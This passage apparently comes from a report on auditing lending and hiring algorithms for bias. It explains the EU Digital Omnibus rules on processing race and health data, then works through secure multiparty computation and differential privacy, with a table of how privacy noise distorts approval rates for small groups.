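A file on people's race, religion or health can do serious harm if it leaks or if someone uses it for another purpose. Inference has the further problem that a company assigns a race to people who never agreed to it. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process such "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. (Sex and age are not among these categories.)

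The argument for an exception is that leaving race out of the files doesn't keep it out of the decisions, as Calder's ZIP-code model shows, and stops anyone from measuring the result. The AI Act originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems. The amending law, which also postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

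Under Article 4a, an organisation may process special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation uses up-to-date privacy measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
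- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For the newly covered organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which is a feedback loop. The article allows these organisations to look for bias but does not require them to.

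Another commentary on Mondaq reports that, while the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities supported its aim of dealing with practical problems but warned that it must not weaken the protection of personal data. The final conditions partly meet that concern, but they also make external audits harder. The ban on access by other parties makes it risky for a company to rely on Article 4a when giving race data to an outside auditor, and it is unclear whether an audit firm working on the company's own computers would count as another party. The safest course may be for the company to run the auditor's program and return only totals. Because the company must delete the data, it may have to collect it again for a repeat audit to check whether a repair has lasted.

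### Adding up counts without revealing them

Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose Calder approved 120 Black applicants, and two other lenders approved 45 and 300. The three lenders could learn that they approved 465 in total without revealing their individual counts to one another.

Calder splits its count, 120, into three random-looking numbers, such as 513, 902 and 705, which add up to 2,120 and so match the count in the last three digits. Calder keeps one number and sends one to each of the other lenders, which split their own counts in the same way. Each lender adds the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to a number ending in 465, the correct total, and no lender has seen another's count. By repeating this for all applicants and for each race, the lenders can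 calculate pooled approval rates.

The same idea could replace the trusted third party. The statistics office would hold the data on race, Calder would hold the decisions, and a more complex version of the calculation would produce approval rates by race without either seeing the other's records.

The method keeps the inputs private, but the result can still reveal them. If only two lenders took part, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. The method also can't detect if a lender enters a false count. Showing that the decisions came from the model under audit requires the separate kind of proof described earlier.

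### Why noise hurts small groups most

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one person. Suppose Calder reports that it approved 7 of 17 Native American applicants, then corrects this to 6 of 16 after one of them withdraws. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that Calder had approved that person.

To prevent this, Calder would add random noise to the number before publishing it. A method is differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results R:

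P(result in R | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in R | D′)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 11 percent. At ε = 1, the same change can multiply that probability by up to 2.7. For a count that one person can change by at most one, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about 14 people, whether the group has 20 members or 10,000.

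The next table shows the effect on a published approval rate of 50 percent when the group's size is already public. Errors are standard deviations in percentage points.

| People in the group | Ordinary sampling error | Error from noise, ε = 1 | Error from noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 20 | 11 | 7 | 71 |

Sampling error in a group's approval rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, while the error from noise added for privacy is inversely proportional to the size itself. Strong privacy protection therefore barely affects the approval rate for a group of 10,000 people but makes it meaningless for a group of 20.

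This is a serious problem for discrimination audits, which are often about minorities. If an auditor tests each position separately, as in the pymetrics study, and a position has 30 Black applicants, noise at ε = 0.1 would add an error of 47 percentage points to their selection rate. Pooling positions would reduce the noise but could hide a gap within one position. Publishing more results also weakens the privacy protection, because ten counts about the same people, each at ε = 0.1, can add up to ε = 1.

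Adding noise to the figures in a report protects people's privacy from its readers, so auditors bound by confidentiality rules don't need noise in the data they use. It is reasonable to let vetted auditors work with exact counts inside a secure facility and add noise only to the figures they publish. For the smallest groups, the published figures would be too rough for readers to check the auditor's judgement, so they would have to rely on it.
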